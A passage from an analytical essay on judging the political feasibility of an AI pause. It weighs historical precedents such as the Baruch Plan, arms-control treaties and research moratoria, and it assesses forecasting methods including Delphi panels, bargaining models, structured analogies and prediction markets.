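The sceptics were much worse at predicting what would follow if the plan failed. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It took less than four. Two of the government's senior scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Few people could challenge Groves's estimate because it relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Judgements about whether a proposal is feasible often come with a forecast of what will happen without it, and the two should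 be scored separately.

The plan failed even though it had quickly entered the Overton window. Within ten months of Hiroshima, the US government, the most powerful in the world, had officially proposed putting its atomic bombs under international ownership. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this speed to the shock of the new technology and a sense after the war that ordinary politics had failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly concludes that new technologies can briefly make ambitious proposals viable, although most still fail. Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban has not got nearly as far as Baruch's plan did.

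Governments later adopted weaker controls. They set up the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, banned most nuclear tests in 1963 and agreed a non-proliferation treaty in 1968. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. A prediction in 1946 that international control of atomic energy was impossible would therefore have been correct about Baruch's plan but not about inspections.

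### Disarmament and a world carbon price

In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed at the UN that every country abolish its armed forces within four years. Many Western officials dismissed this as propaganda. Yet in September 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly endorsed "general and complete disarmament", under which countries would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and contribute troops to a UN peace force. Each government presented a draft treaty in Geneva the following spring. The Americans wanted to inspect the weapons a country kept as well as those it destroyed, and the Soviets regarded this as espionage. The two sides never resolved such differences, and the world now spends more than $2 trillion a year on its armed forces.

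Governments have never officially agreed to a single worldwide carbon price. Many economists favour one because each company would make every cut that was cheaper than paying the price, which would reduce emissions at the lowest total cost. Sceptics answer that governments would never agree on the level and that poor countries would refuse to pay what rich ones do, and so far they have been right. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own targets. By 2025 about 80 national and regional schemes covered roughly a quarter of the world's emissions, at prices from less than $1 a tonne to more than $100.

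Both verdicts have been right so far but could still prove wrong. A list of rejected proposals drawn up in 2002 could have included same-sex marriage across the United States, which became legal nationwide 13 years later. However, a sceptic who said disarmament would not happen within fifty years was right, because 65 years have now passed without it.

### Treaties that did not do what they promised

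Other sceptics concede that governments will sign an agreement but expect it to change little. In August 1928 fifteen countries signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy but had no means of enforcement. More than 60 countries eventually joined. The US Senate approved it by 85 votes to 1, but Carter Glass of Virginia, who voted in favour, said he did not think it was worth a postage stamp as a route to permanent peace. Japan, Italy and Germany had all signed, but Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, and Germany invaded Poland in 1939.

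The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro defend the pact, arguing that it gradually removed the legal right to keep conquered territory. The prosecutors at Nuremberg also relied on it when they charged German leaders with waging aggressive war. Glass was still right that it would not achieve its stated aim. His example also shows why adoption is a poor measure of success, since senators could vote for the pact almost unanimously because it required no immediate action from them.

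The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required much more of its members, who had to destroy their stocks and stop making new ones. But the treaty provided no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the convention and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons and on civilian work that served as cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

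A sceptic who said in 1972 that nobody could verify the convention was therefore right for two decades about its most important member. The treaty may still have restrained other countries, since no government now openly has a biological weapons programme. Biological weapons were easy to hide because a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for war. Favaro and Clark have the same worry about AI training runs.

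### How many proposals did critics dismiss?

It would be easy to extend either list, of vindicated campaigners or of vindicated sceptics, and neither would reveal how often dismissals are right. Suppose a historian finds 30 proposals that critics dismissed and governments later adopted. They would make a striking book. But if critics dismissed 1,000 comparable proposals over the same period, the share adopted is

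30 ÷ 1,000 = 3 per cent.

If the pool contained 100 proposals, the share would be 30 per cent, and if it contained 10,000, the share would be 0.3 per cent. Nobody knows the size of the pool. Most dismissals are made in conversation or by ignoring the proposal, most abandoned proposals leave little trace, and it is unclear whether ten drafts of one treaty count as one proposal or ten. The count of 30 is also uncertain, because a more thorough search will find more cases.

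Even if the 3 per cent adoption rate for dismissed proposals is reliable, showing that critics can tell good prospects from bad requires comparing it with the rate for equally ambitious proposals that nobody dismissed. If that rate is 30 per cent, a dismissal is strong evidence against a proposal, but if it is 4 per cent, critics are merely noticing that ambitious proposals usually fail.

A proper study would collect proposals on a given date, record which ones experts dismissed, and follow all of them for perhaps twenty years. Gilens did part of this when he followed proposals from survey questions for four years, but did not record experts' predictions.

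### Technologies that people gave up

Many sceptics of an AI pause appeal to the history of technology instead of the history of treaties. They argue that somebody will build any technology that is useful enough. This implies that technological restraint, a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that people could have pursued, should be very rare.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, disputes this in *Paths Untaken*, published by Verfassungsblog (2022). He had collected about 160 possible examples of delay and restraint, though he warned that many needed much more investigation. Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early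 plan for something like an internet. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

Maas thinks that decisions to hold back a technology are more common than people realise. People remember new weapons and failed treaties, but a machine that nobody built is mentioned in a footnote at best. Records may be secret or lost. Historians who do find an abandoned project may assume it would never have worked, even if people chose to stop it. Missing cases make campaigns for new policies look more successful than they were, but they make restraint look less successful, because here the missing cases are the successes.

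The 160 cases on his list also cannot give a rate unless we know how many tempting technologies people did pursue. Some entries are not restraint in the ordinary sense of deciding to forgo a technology because it is dangerous. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

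Critics go further and suspect that people dropped many of these technologies because they were unworkable or uneconomic. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel picked out electric cars, which had a large share of the American market around 1900. Maas had attributed their decline to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. Gietelink Oldenziel found this deeply implausible and pointed to the weakness of batteries, whose average energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. His objection is persuasive for cars, although the popularity of petrol engines must also have reduced the money available to improve batteries.

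How much the objection matters in general depends on how many useful technologies there are to find. The economist Matt Clancy notes that inventors explore only a small part of what is possible, and that an early lead, often gained by luck, can last. But he also says that only a few designs may be any good, in which case inventors would end up with much the same ones whatever they tried first. If so, most abandoned projects were probably poor ideas.

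Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate. In some of his cases officials seem to have thought that the technology would not work or would cost too much, and in others they were fighting over budgets or bargaining with another country. He finds real concern about risk, treaty obligations, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". An AI pause would be restraint of this kind, so only a small part of the 160 cases is relevant evidence.

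The objection does not apply to the nuclear programmes, because nuclear weapons work. Nine countries have them today. If each programme belonged to a different country, 22 to 29 of the programmes, or about 71 to 76 per cent, were in countries that now have no nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But not all these countries stopped voluntarily. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to give up their programmes, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor.

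The percentage also depends on whether we count countries or technologies. Most countries that pursued nuclear weapons gave up, but the world still has the weapons. The first five countries to build them all still have them, and many of the countries that stopped could rely on one of those five for protection. An AI pause would require the leaders in the field to stop, which has never happened with nuclear weapons.

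AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, who argues that slowing AI down is more feasible than people assume, has looked for cases in which the temptation was large and the technology sound. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three that the group has investigated, with about a dozen more that it has not. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises the three:

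- Geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at about a thousandth of the cost. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research.
- Nuclear power works, but Italy banned it, and Korzekwa says that safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Other causes, such as poor project management, probably contributed.
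- Human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Researchers ran none until regulators had approved several vaccines.

These cases are better evidence than an abandoned hovertrain that people can hold back a technology despite a strong incentive to use it. Korzekwa's main doubt is whether those who held back would have gained much themselves. A country that cools the planet shares the benefit with everyone, and a drug company would not have sold many more vaccines by starting a month early. He expects AI companies to find it easier to keep the value they create. He also says taboos can be fragile. After the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

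### Moratoria that ended and moratoria that lasted

Scientists have sometimes paused their own work. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they understood the risks. Researchers appear to have complied. Scientists at a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions, and the American government issued guidelines in 1976.

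The moratorium is a real precedent for a voluntary pause, but the circumstances made it easier. It lasted about seven months, the field was small and depended on public grants, and there were no products to sell yet. Genentech, the first company to build a large business on the technique, was founded in 1976. Proposing a similar pause five years after the moratorium would have meant asking investors, as well as scientists, to wait.

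Limits on editing the human germline, which changes genes that children inherit, have held for longer. Dozens of countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The first violation came to light in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The bans have so far prevented an industry from developing, though the temptation is fairly weak, since most couples who carry a serious inherited disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one.

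President John F. Kennedy feared that restraint would fail with nuclear weapons. At a press conference on 21 March 1963, he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, as Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* quotes him. According to Realtime1960s, a site that retells the decade's news, he added that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. He also said there might be 25 in the 1970s. There were six nuclear powers by 1970 and seven by 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which tested a device in 1974.

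Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and his forecast was conditional on the talks failing. They partly succeeded that August, so we cannot score the forecast as right or wrong. We also cannot tell how much of the gap between his forecast and the outcome was due to the treaties, and how much to American alliances, threats or the cost of a bomb. But in 1963 many well-informed people expected nuclear weapons to spread to almost every country able to build them, and this did not happen.

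Matthew Barnett worries about the opposite, that an AI pause might last too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he gives a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions will delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He distinguishes moratoria that authorities soon lifted, such as the one on recombinant DNA, from those that became lasting bans, such as the ones on human cloning. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months, and it eventually closed all its plants. Barnett expects an AI pause to be extended by default, because he sees no way to prove that a new system is safe.

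His examples are not a sample, so his estimate of 10 to 50 per cent cannot come from them. He also counts the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests as a 1958 moratorium that a treaty later made permanent, but the Soviet Union and the United States both resumed testing in 1961, before they signed the treaty. His estimate also covers more than an AI pause, because it includes regulation so strict that it works like a ban. Someone could therefore accept his figure and still think a declared pause very unlikely.

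Barnett doubts that a pause could last more than a few decades without something like a worldwide police state. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If a ban raised the price of hardware by 1,000 per cent, or elevenfold, falling prices would cancel the increase in seven to ten years, after about three and a half halvings. Better algorithms would shorten this period. The estimate assumes that chips would keep improving during a ban on AI, although much of the money for better chips now comes from AI.

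*The Closing Window* (2026) warns, as Scher and colleagues do, that governments may lose the chance to restrain AI as chips spread. It adds that companies keep publishing ways to train a model across scattered sites. If this concern is justified, a mistaken judgement that a pause is infeasible could become correct within ten years.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

Maas names three features that seem to have helped countries give up a technology on their own. He finds them weak or absent in AI, and does not claim that his history makes restraint of AI likely. One of the features is a long and uncertain development with no profitable uses along the way. A nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, costs money every year and earns nothing until it flies, so each budget is a chance to cancel it. An AI developer can sell each model while it works on the next, so anyone who wants to stop the next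 model has to overcome opposition from those who profit from the current one.

The second is control by a single institution. In the early 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA ended its ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to build "machines that think", with a single decision. No single institution could now stop frontier AI. The third is public aversion, on which his 2022 judgement may be out of date. Korzekwa wrote a year later that the public seemed ready to support concrete limits, and PauseAI's polls suggest the same, though the opposition people express in polls is much weaker than the revulsion many feel at human cloning.

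Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack gains little from more of them, whereas they see no such plateau in AI. Without one, rivals will find it harder to agree on where to stop. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) contrasts atomic bombs, which are expensive and hard to hide, with AI weapons, which it expects to be neither. That is a fair description of finished software, but it is less accurate for the large clusters of chips that Scher and colleagues want to monitor. *Silicon Sovereigns* also says there is no political appetite for an AI agency as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that agency was founded eleven years after the Baruch Plan.

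No single reference class fits every AI proposal, because the proposals ask different people to stop.

| AI proposal | Closest past cases | What happened | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company delays a training run | Recombinant DNA moratorium | Scientists complied for seven months | Rivals profit from the delay |
| One country stops or severely limits training | Nuclear power in Italy and Germany | Governments closed a working industry | Other energy sources could replace nuclear power |
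| Leading powers stop together | Baruch Plan, Biological Weapons Convention | One failed, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the other | Large clusters of chips may be easier to detect than weapons laboratories |
| Other countries agree not to catch up | Abandoned nuclear programmes | Most countries gave up | Software is easy to copy, and AI has many civilian uses |

People who cite the abandoned nuclear programmes as grounds for optimism about a worldwide pause are using the bottom row to predict the one above it. The third row is the right one for a treaty between the United States and China, and its record is poor, though it has very few cases. Adding the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 would improve the record, since the United States and Russia both declared large stocks and destroyed them under inspection, but by then those weapons had little military value and earned nobody a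 profit. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they apply the third row to a national law, because a legislature can close a domestic industry without a rival state's consent.

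## Methods for forecasting political feasibility

A treaty in which the leading powers stop AI development together has too few precedents to give a useful base rate. Forecasters can still question experts more carefully, calculate what a negotiation would produce, study the closest precedents or see what people will bet. Nobody designed these methods for AI policy, but researchers have tested most of them on other political or technical forecasts.

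### Delphi panels

Dror wanted to estimate political feasibility with the Delphi method, which RAND had developed from the late 1940s to collect expert opinion. A director sends the same questionnaire to each expert, and the experts answer separately and anonymously, so nobody defers to a famous colleague. The director then sends back a summary, typically the median answer and the range covering the middle half, often with some of the experts' reasons, and the experts can change their answers in the next round. After a few rounds, the director reports the final median as the panel's forecast.

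Dror outlined three schemes for using Delphi on policy, which deal with time spans, probabilities, and combinations of conditions and assumptions. A panel of experts might estimate the earliest year in which Congress could pass a compute cap, the chance that it will do so within ten years, and how a serious accident would change that chance. To answer such questions, experts have to give the dates and numbers that most judgements of infeasibility lack. Dror proposed these schemes but had not tested them.

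The main danger is that a panel can come to agree without learning anything. Suppose five experts put the chance of a cap at 1, 2, 5, 20 and 40 per cent. They see that the median is 5 and, without finding out anything new about Congress, answer 3, 4, 5, 8 and 12 in the second round. The median stays at 5, but the range shrinks from 39 points to 9. Someone who saw only the second round would think the experts were much surer than they had been.

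RAND itself published a severe critique of Delphi, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which compared the methods of about 150 Delphi studies with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. Sackman complained that directors chose "experts" unsystematically, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgements on complex issues. Experts and laymen often gave indistinguishable answers. He described the panels' agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it. He admitted that he had not proved most of the results wrong, since he had not surveyed all the applications.

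The forecasts have a mixed record. An early RAND panel correctly expected oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation, but it also expected controlled fusion power, limited control of the weather and a manned landing on Mars. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that their predictions had been over-optimistic and that many of them had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project. These forecasts were mostly about what engineers would achieve, and the same enthusiasm for a technology may not affect forecasts of what legislators will do.

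Sackman's conclusion about the procedure itself now looks too harsh. In a 1999 review of experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. But many of the participants were students, and many of the questions had answers in an almanac. Somebody in the group may know the answer to such a question, and others can recognise a good reason when they see it, but no panellist knows whether Congress will pass a compute cap in 2032.

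One of Sackman's complaints was that Delphi forecasts remain suspect as long as nobody links the questions to outcomes that others can verify. The director of a Delphi study can easily act on this by asking about a defined event with a deadline and keeping the answers, which at least makes it possible to check later how accurate the panel was.

### Bargaining models

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, thinks that experts know many facts but have no special skill in turning them into predictions. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), he therefore uses experts only as a source of facts about the people involved, and uses a model to make the prediction.

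The analyst draws a scale for the disputed issue and lists the actors who will try to influence it. Experts then estimate each actor's position on the scale, its power (how much it could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as they could) and the salience of the issue, meaning the priority that the actor gives it. Power multiplied by salience is the actor's weight. In this invented example, 0 stands for no limit on training compute and 100 for a strict limit:

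| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 10 | 25 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Undecided legislators | 50 | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Supporters of a strict cap | 90 | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |

The simplest forecast is the weighted mean of the positions:

(20 × 10 + 15 × 50 + 18 × 90) ÷ 53 = 48.5.

Another method is the weighted median, the position at which the weights, added up from one end of the scale, pass half the total. The total here is 53, so half is 26.5. The companies' weight is 20, and adding the legislators' weight brings the sum to 35, so the median is the legislators' position, 50. Both methods predict a moderate limit.

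Now an accident frightens the legislators. They move to 70, and the salience of the issue for them rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises their weight to 27. The mean becomes

(20 × 10 + 27 × 70 + 18 × 90) ÷ 65 = 57.1,

and the median becomes 70. The forecast has moved towards a strict limit, although the companies and the campaigners want exactly what they wanted before. An analyst can run this calculation in advance to see which actors matter most, but the model contains nothing that would predict the accident.

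The answer also depends on numbers that nobody can measure precisely. If the companies had twice as much power as the experts thought, their weight before the accident would be 40 instead of 20. The mean would fall from 48.5 to 37.9 and the median from 50 to 10, which is almost no limit.

Bueno de Mesquita's own models add strategy to these inputs. In the older one, which he calls the expected utility model, each actor considers whether to challenge each of the others. The target may give in because it cares little about the issue. If it resists, the two sides enter a contest that depends on their relative power and on the support they expect from third parties. If s is the target's salience and p is the challenger's chance of winning the contest, the challenge succeeds with probability

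(1 − s) + s × p.

If the companies have a 40 per cent chance of winning a contest with the legislators, their challenge succeeds 70 per cent of the time when the legislators' salience is 0.5 and 46 per cent when it is 0.9. A weak lobby can win often in this model because its opponents are focused on other issues. The computer compares each challenge with leaving the other actor alone.

*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) introduced a newer version, in which experts also estimate a fourth number, the actor's resolve, or how strongly the actor prefers holding out to accepting some agreement. Actors in this model don't know whether their rivals prefer coercion to compromise or would fight back if coerced, and they revise their beliefs after each round. Play stops when the actors as a whole would expect to lose from another round. Bueno de Mesquita describes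 some of the rules, including this stopping rule, as arbitrary.

The best-known claim about these models is that the older one was right about 90 per cent of the time in more than 1,700 cases. It comes from evaluations by Stanley Feder, a former analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The questions included who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that the 90 per cent figure is less clear than he would like, because most of the assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. The CIA also hasn't declassified the dates of the questions, so outsiders can't judge how hard the questions were at the time.

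According to Feder, the government analysts who supplied the data were also right about 90 per cent of the time. Kesten Green, a researcher who has promoted rival forecasting methods, concluded that the model did no better than the experts. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out half of the finding, which is that the model predicted the precise outcome about 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as the analysts did. If Feder's figures are right, the model added precision to judgements that were already broadly correct. That would help a diplomat predict the terms of a deal, but it would be much less help in predicting whether there will be a deal.

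Tetlock called the record impressive but had two doubts about it. A forecaster who is right 90 per cent of the time may have had easy questions, like a meteorologist who says it won't rain in Phoenix. The average of several experts also usually beats a single expert, so the model might only be averaging expert opinions.

Tests on the European Union (EU) address the second doubt. Researchers had recorded the starting positions of governments and EU institutions on 162 disputed issues, and the outcomes, on scales from 0 to 100. Bueno de Mesquita ran his models on these issues and on nine others for which he also had estimates of resolve. The figures show the average distance between forecast and outcome when every actor has equal power.

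| Method | 162 issues | Nine issues with full data |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30.2 | 21.5 |
| Newer model | 22.8 | 8.9 |
| Weighted mean of starting positions | 22.5 | 11.8 |
| Weighted median of starting positions | 28.2 | 29.4 |

Across the 162 issues, the weighted mean, which anyone could calculate by hand, was slightly more accurate than the newer model and much more accurate than the older one. Achen (2009), in *Evaluating political decision-making models*, had already compared the rival theories of EU decisions and, as Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges, found that the weighted mean did at least as well as any of the complex models. Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, tested a model on the same data that did better than the weighted mean, with an average error of 19.5. Strategic models can therefore be more accurate than averaging, but only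 slightly.

Bueno de Mesquita objects that the EU is a poor place to test his models, because its members deal with one another repeatedly and trade favours, whereas he assumes hard bargaining. He also had to give every actor the same resolve on the 162 issues. The results on the nine issues with full data favour him, but that is a small sample, and he was testing his own model. When he replaced the experts' estimates of resolve for those issues with a neutral value of 50, the newer model's average error rose from 8.9 to about 22. Its advantage therefore depends on good estimates of each actor's resolve, which would be difficult to get for the Chinese government.

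In another test relevant to radical change, Bueno de Mesquita gave the newer model data from 1980 and had it predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. Through the 1980s, a forecast of no change had an average error of 8 points out of 100, against the model's 16. From 2001 to 2008 the model was more accurate, with an error of 19 points against 29. He says that the model predicted changes too early and that the end of the Cold War then brought them about. He ran the test with the outcomes already known, so it is weaker evidence than a real forecast, but it shows that a method that expects large changes can be less accurate than a forecast of no change for ten years before it becomes more accurate. He also made at least one real forecast of infeasibility. In a book he finished before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, he correctly predicted that the summit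 would fail, when most commentators expected more from it.

The EU tests are weak evidence about whether a government will act at all. On 35 disputed issues in the EU's economic rules between 1997 and 2013, a weighted mean of this kind missed the outcome by 18 points on average, while a forecast of no change missed by 59. But governments badly needed those reforms. In 1997, for example, some countries might have been shut out of the euro if negotiations had collapsed. If Congress fails to agree on a compute cap, the law stays as it is, which suits the cap's opponents. In the invented example, the forecast of 48.5 depends on the companies having to compromise, and if their allies in the Senate can block the bill, the outcome is 0.

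### Structured analogies and role-playing

Green and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, studied conflicts whose outcome depends on how a few parties respond to one another. They gave people descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between Middle Eastern countries over water, and asked them to pick from a short list the decision the parties eventually made. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

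Experts were also no more accurate when they were confident. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 28 per cent of the 68 forecasts that experts made with high confidence were correct, compared with 41 per cent of the 35 that they made with low confidence. With so few forecasts, the difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to trust experts' confident forecasts more.

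In Green and Armstrong's structured analogies method, experts list past conflicts that resemble the present one, rate how similar each is, and match each past outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derives the forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case, so that experts can't ignore the evidence they listed. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reports that 46 per cent of these forecasts were right on the same eight conflicts. The figure was 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts work together made no difference to accuracy.

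Green and Armstrong's later Wharton Magazine article for the general public, *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, gives 60 per cent as the accuracy of structured analogies in general. This is misleading because only the best-placed experts achieved that accuracy. Few people could qualify as such experts on an AI treaty, since they would need to have both worked on such a treaty and taken part in something similar.

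An expert who applied the method to a joint pause by the United States and China might rate the Baruch Plan 7 out of 10 for similarity and the INF Treaty 6. The rule then predicts that the two countries will not agree. Another expert who swapped the two ratings would get the opposite forecast. Experts also draw the analogies from memory, so they are more likely to list famous treaties than forgotten drafts. Still, critics can inspect the list and dispute a rating, which they can't do with a bare statement that a pause is impossible.

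Role-playing can produce a forecast without a past case. In Green's version, called simulated interaction, an administrator gives each participant a description of the conflict and the role of one of the parties, and the participants negotiate until they reach a decision or run out of time. Several groups do this, and their most common decision is the forecast. Wharton Magazine reports that these forecasts were right 62 per cent of the time, although many of the role-players were students. Game theorists, who study how people respond to one another's choices, were right about a third of the time when they forecast such conflicts without role-playing.

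A plausible explanation is that people struggle to work out in their heads how several parties will react over many moves, and that acting it out spares them from having to. Role-playing could therefore help forecast a new kind of negotiation. But students who play Chinese and American officials know nothing about secret intelligence or the balance of factions in Beijing, and the administrator's description of the situation can push them towards an answer. The exercise also assumes that the negotiation takes place. It might therefore show whether two governments would agree on a pause if they discussed one, which is close to conditional feasibility, but not whether they will hold such talks.

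All these percentages come from eight conflicts. Replacing a few of them could have changed the ranking of the methods, and none was about whether a government would adopt a sweeping law.

### Feasibility spaces

Climate researchers face a similar problem. Their models often show that the world could limit warming to 1.5 °C if countries closed coal plants very quickly, but not whether any government would do it. Energy policy researchers Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp call an option feasible if people can do it under realistic assumptions. They describe two ways to judge feasibility, using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms. Analysts taking the inside view treat the problem as unique and look for the barriers that leaders would have to overcome. Those taking the outside view look at what happened in similar cases.

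Jewell and Cherp try to combine the two in what they call a feasibility space. A researcher first collects past cases of the same kind of change and measures how fast or how far each went. The researcher then records the conditions that probably made the change easier or harder, such as national wealth or dependence on the industry, and plots the cases on a graph with these measures as the axes. Finally, the researcher adds the proposed change to the graph. If it lies among many past cases, it is probably feasible. If only a few extreme cases lie nearby, it would be difficult, and if it lies beyond all of them, it would be unprecedented.

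Britain's move away from coal illustrates the comparison. Coal supplied about 39 per cent of its electricity in 2012 and about 2 per cent in 2019, a fall of about 5.3 percentage points a year. A plan for another country to go from 70 to 10 per cent in ten years would need 6 points a year, slightly faster than Britain. If that country is much poorer and has no gas plants to replace the coal, Britain is not a close match, and the plan goes further beyond the precedents than the difference in speed suggests.

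In 2021 Vadim Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell compared 147 past declines in fossil fuel use with the pathways that would keep warming to 1.5 °C. In nearly half of the pathways, coal use in Asia falls faster than in any of the past cases. Many of the other rapid declines have precedents only where countries replaced oil because they feared for their energy supply, mostly after the price shocks of the 1970s. The comparison doesn't show that the pathways are impossible, but it does show what sort of pressure produced such speed in the past. Governments have not so far treated climate change as that kind of threat.

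The same approach can rank countries. In 2019 Jewell and colleagues compared the members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose governments promise to phase out coal power, with countries that had not joined. The members used and mined less coal and had older plants, so a phase-out would cost them less. They were also richer and had more transparent governments, so they could bear the cost more easily. Germany joined a few months after the study appeared, the United States in 2023 and South Korea in 2025. All three are rich, while China and India had not joined by the end of 2025. This fits the ranking, though all three burned a great deal of coal. The method did not predict when countries would join.

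The fastest past change is a poor guide to how fast change can happen. A researcher in 2012 who set the limit of what is feasible from past coal declines in large rich economies would have placed Britain's decline over the next seven years outside it. The limit moves whenever someone breaks the record, and researchers can't tell in advance who will. A proposal beyond the limit is therefore unproven, but it may still be feasible.

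An AI pause is hard to place on a graph of past cases. Coal phase-outs are easier, because a country's coal power is simple to measure and dozens of countries have reduced it. To compare a pause with past restraint, a researcher might use the industry's share of national investment and the speed at which the government stopped it. The cases would include the closure of nuclear plants in Italy and Germany. But only the United States and China have large frontier AI industries, so no similar countries could supply the missing cases. The method suits a compute cap somewhat better, because a cap can start high and tighten in steps, and each step can be compared with past limits on dangerous materials or equipment.

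### Prediction markets and tournaments

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens by a given date. If the contract for a federal compute cap by 2030 costs 7 cents, traders collectively put the chance at roughly 7 per cent. A congressional aide who knows that the chance is really 20 per cent can expect to profit by buying at 7 cents. Her purchases push up the price, which can therefore reflect information she would never publish.

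In forecasting tournaments, like the one in which Tetlock's team found its superforecasters, the organisers ask people for probabilities and reward them for low Brier scores. They then combine the forecasts, and can give more weight to recent ones and to people with a good record. They can also move the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 per cent, because a plain average tends to be too close to 50 per cent when each person knows a different part of the evidence.

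Neither prediction markets nor forecasting tournaments are clearly better. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or to a tournament and gave them the same 261 questions about world events. The market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the tournament forecasts, but less accurate than the forecasts combined with weights and adjustments. Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, describes markets' improvement over other methods as marginal. Most of the questions in such comparisons closed within a year or so.

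Prediction markets can overprice unlikely events in the distant future. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is a worldwide AI pause within five years costs 5 cents, and a trader knows the true chance is only 1 per cent. She can buy the opposite contract for 95 cents and expect to receive 99 cents, a gain of about 4 per cent in total, or 0.8 per cent a year. She could earn more from a savings account, so she has little reason to correct the price. Some exchanges now pay interest on traders' tied-up money, which reduces the problem. On those that don't, a price of 5 cents on a distant event may mean a probability of 5 per cent or much less. Forecasting tournaments don't tie up money, but their organisers need years and many questions to find out whether a forecaster who says 1 per cent is more accurate than one who says 3 per cent.

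Both also depend on how the question is worded. Traders bet on how the exchange will interpret its own rules, so someone who reads only the title of a contract on "an AI pause" may mistake its price for the probability of a worldwide halt.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

Campaigners usually want to know what would happen if they took a particular action, and conditional questions seem to address this. For example, a prediction market can offer a contract on whether Congress will pass a compute cap if a committee approves the bill. If the committee never approves it, the market cancels all the trades and returns the money. The price therefore estimates the chance that Congress passes the cap in cases where the committee approves the bill.

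That is different from the chance that approval would produce a law, because the political climate that leads a committee to approve a bill also helps the bill on the floor. With invented numbers:

| Political climate | Chance of this climate | Chance that the committee approves | Chance of a law after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 10% | 50% | 40% |
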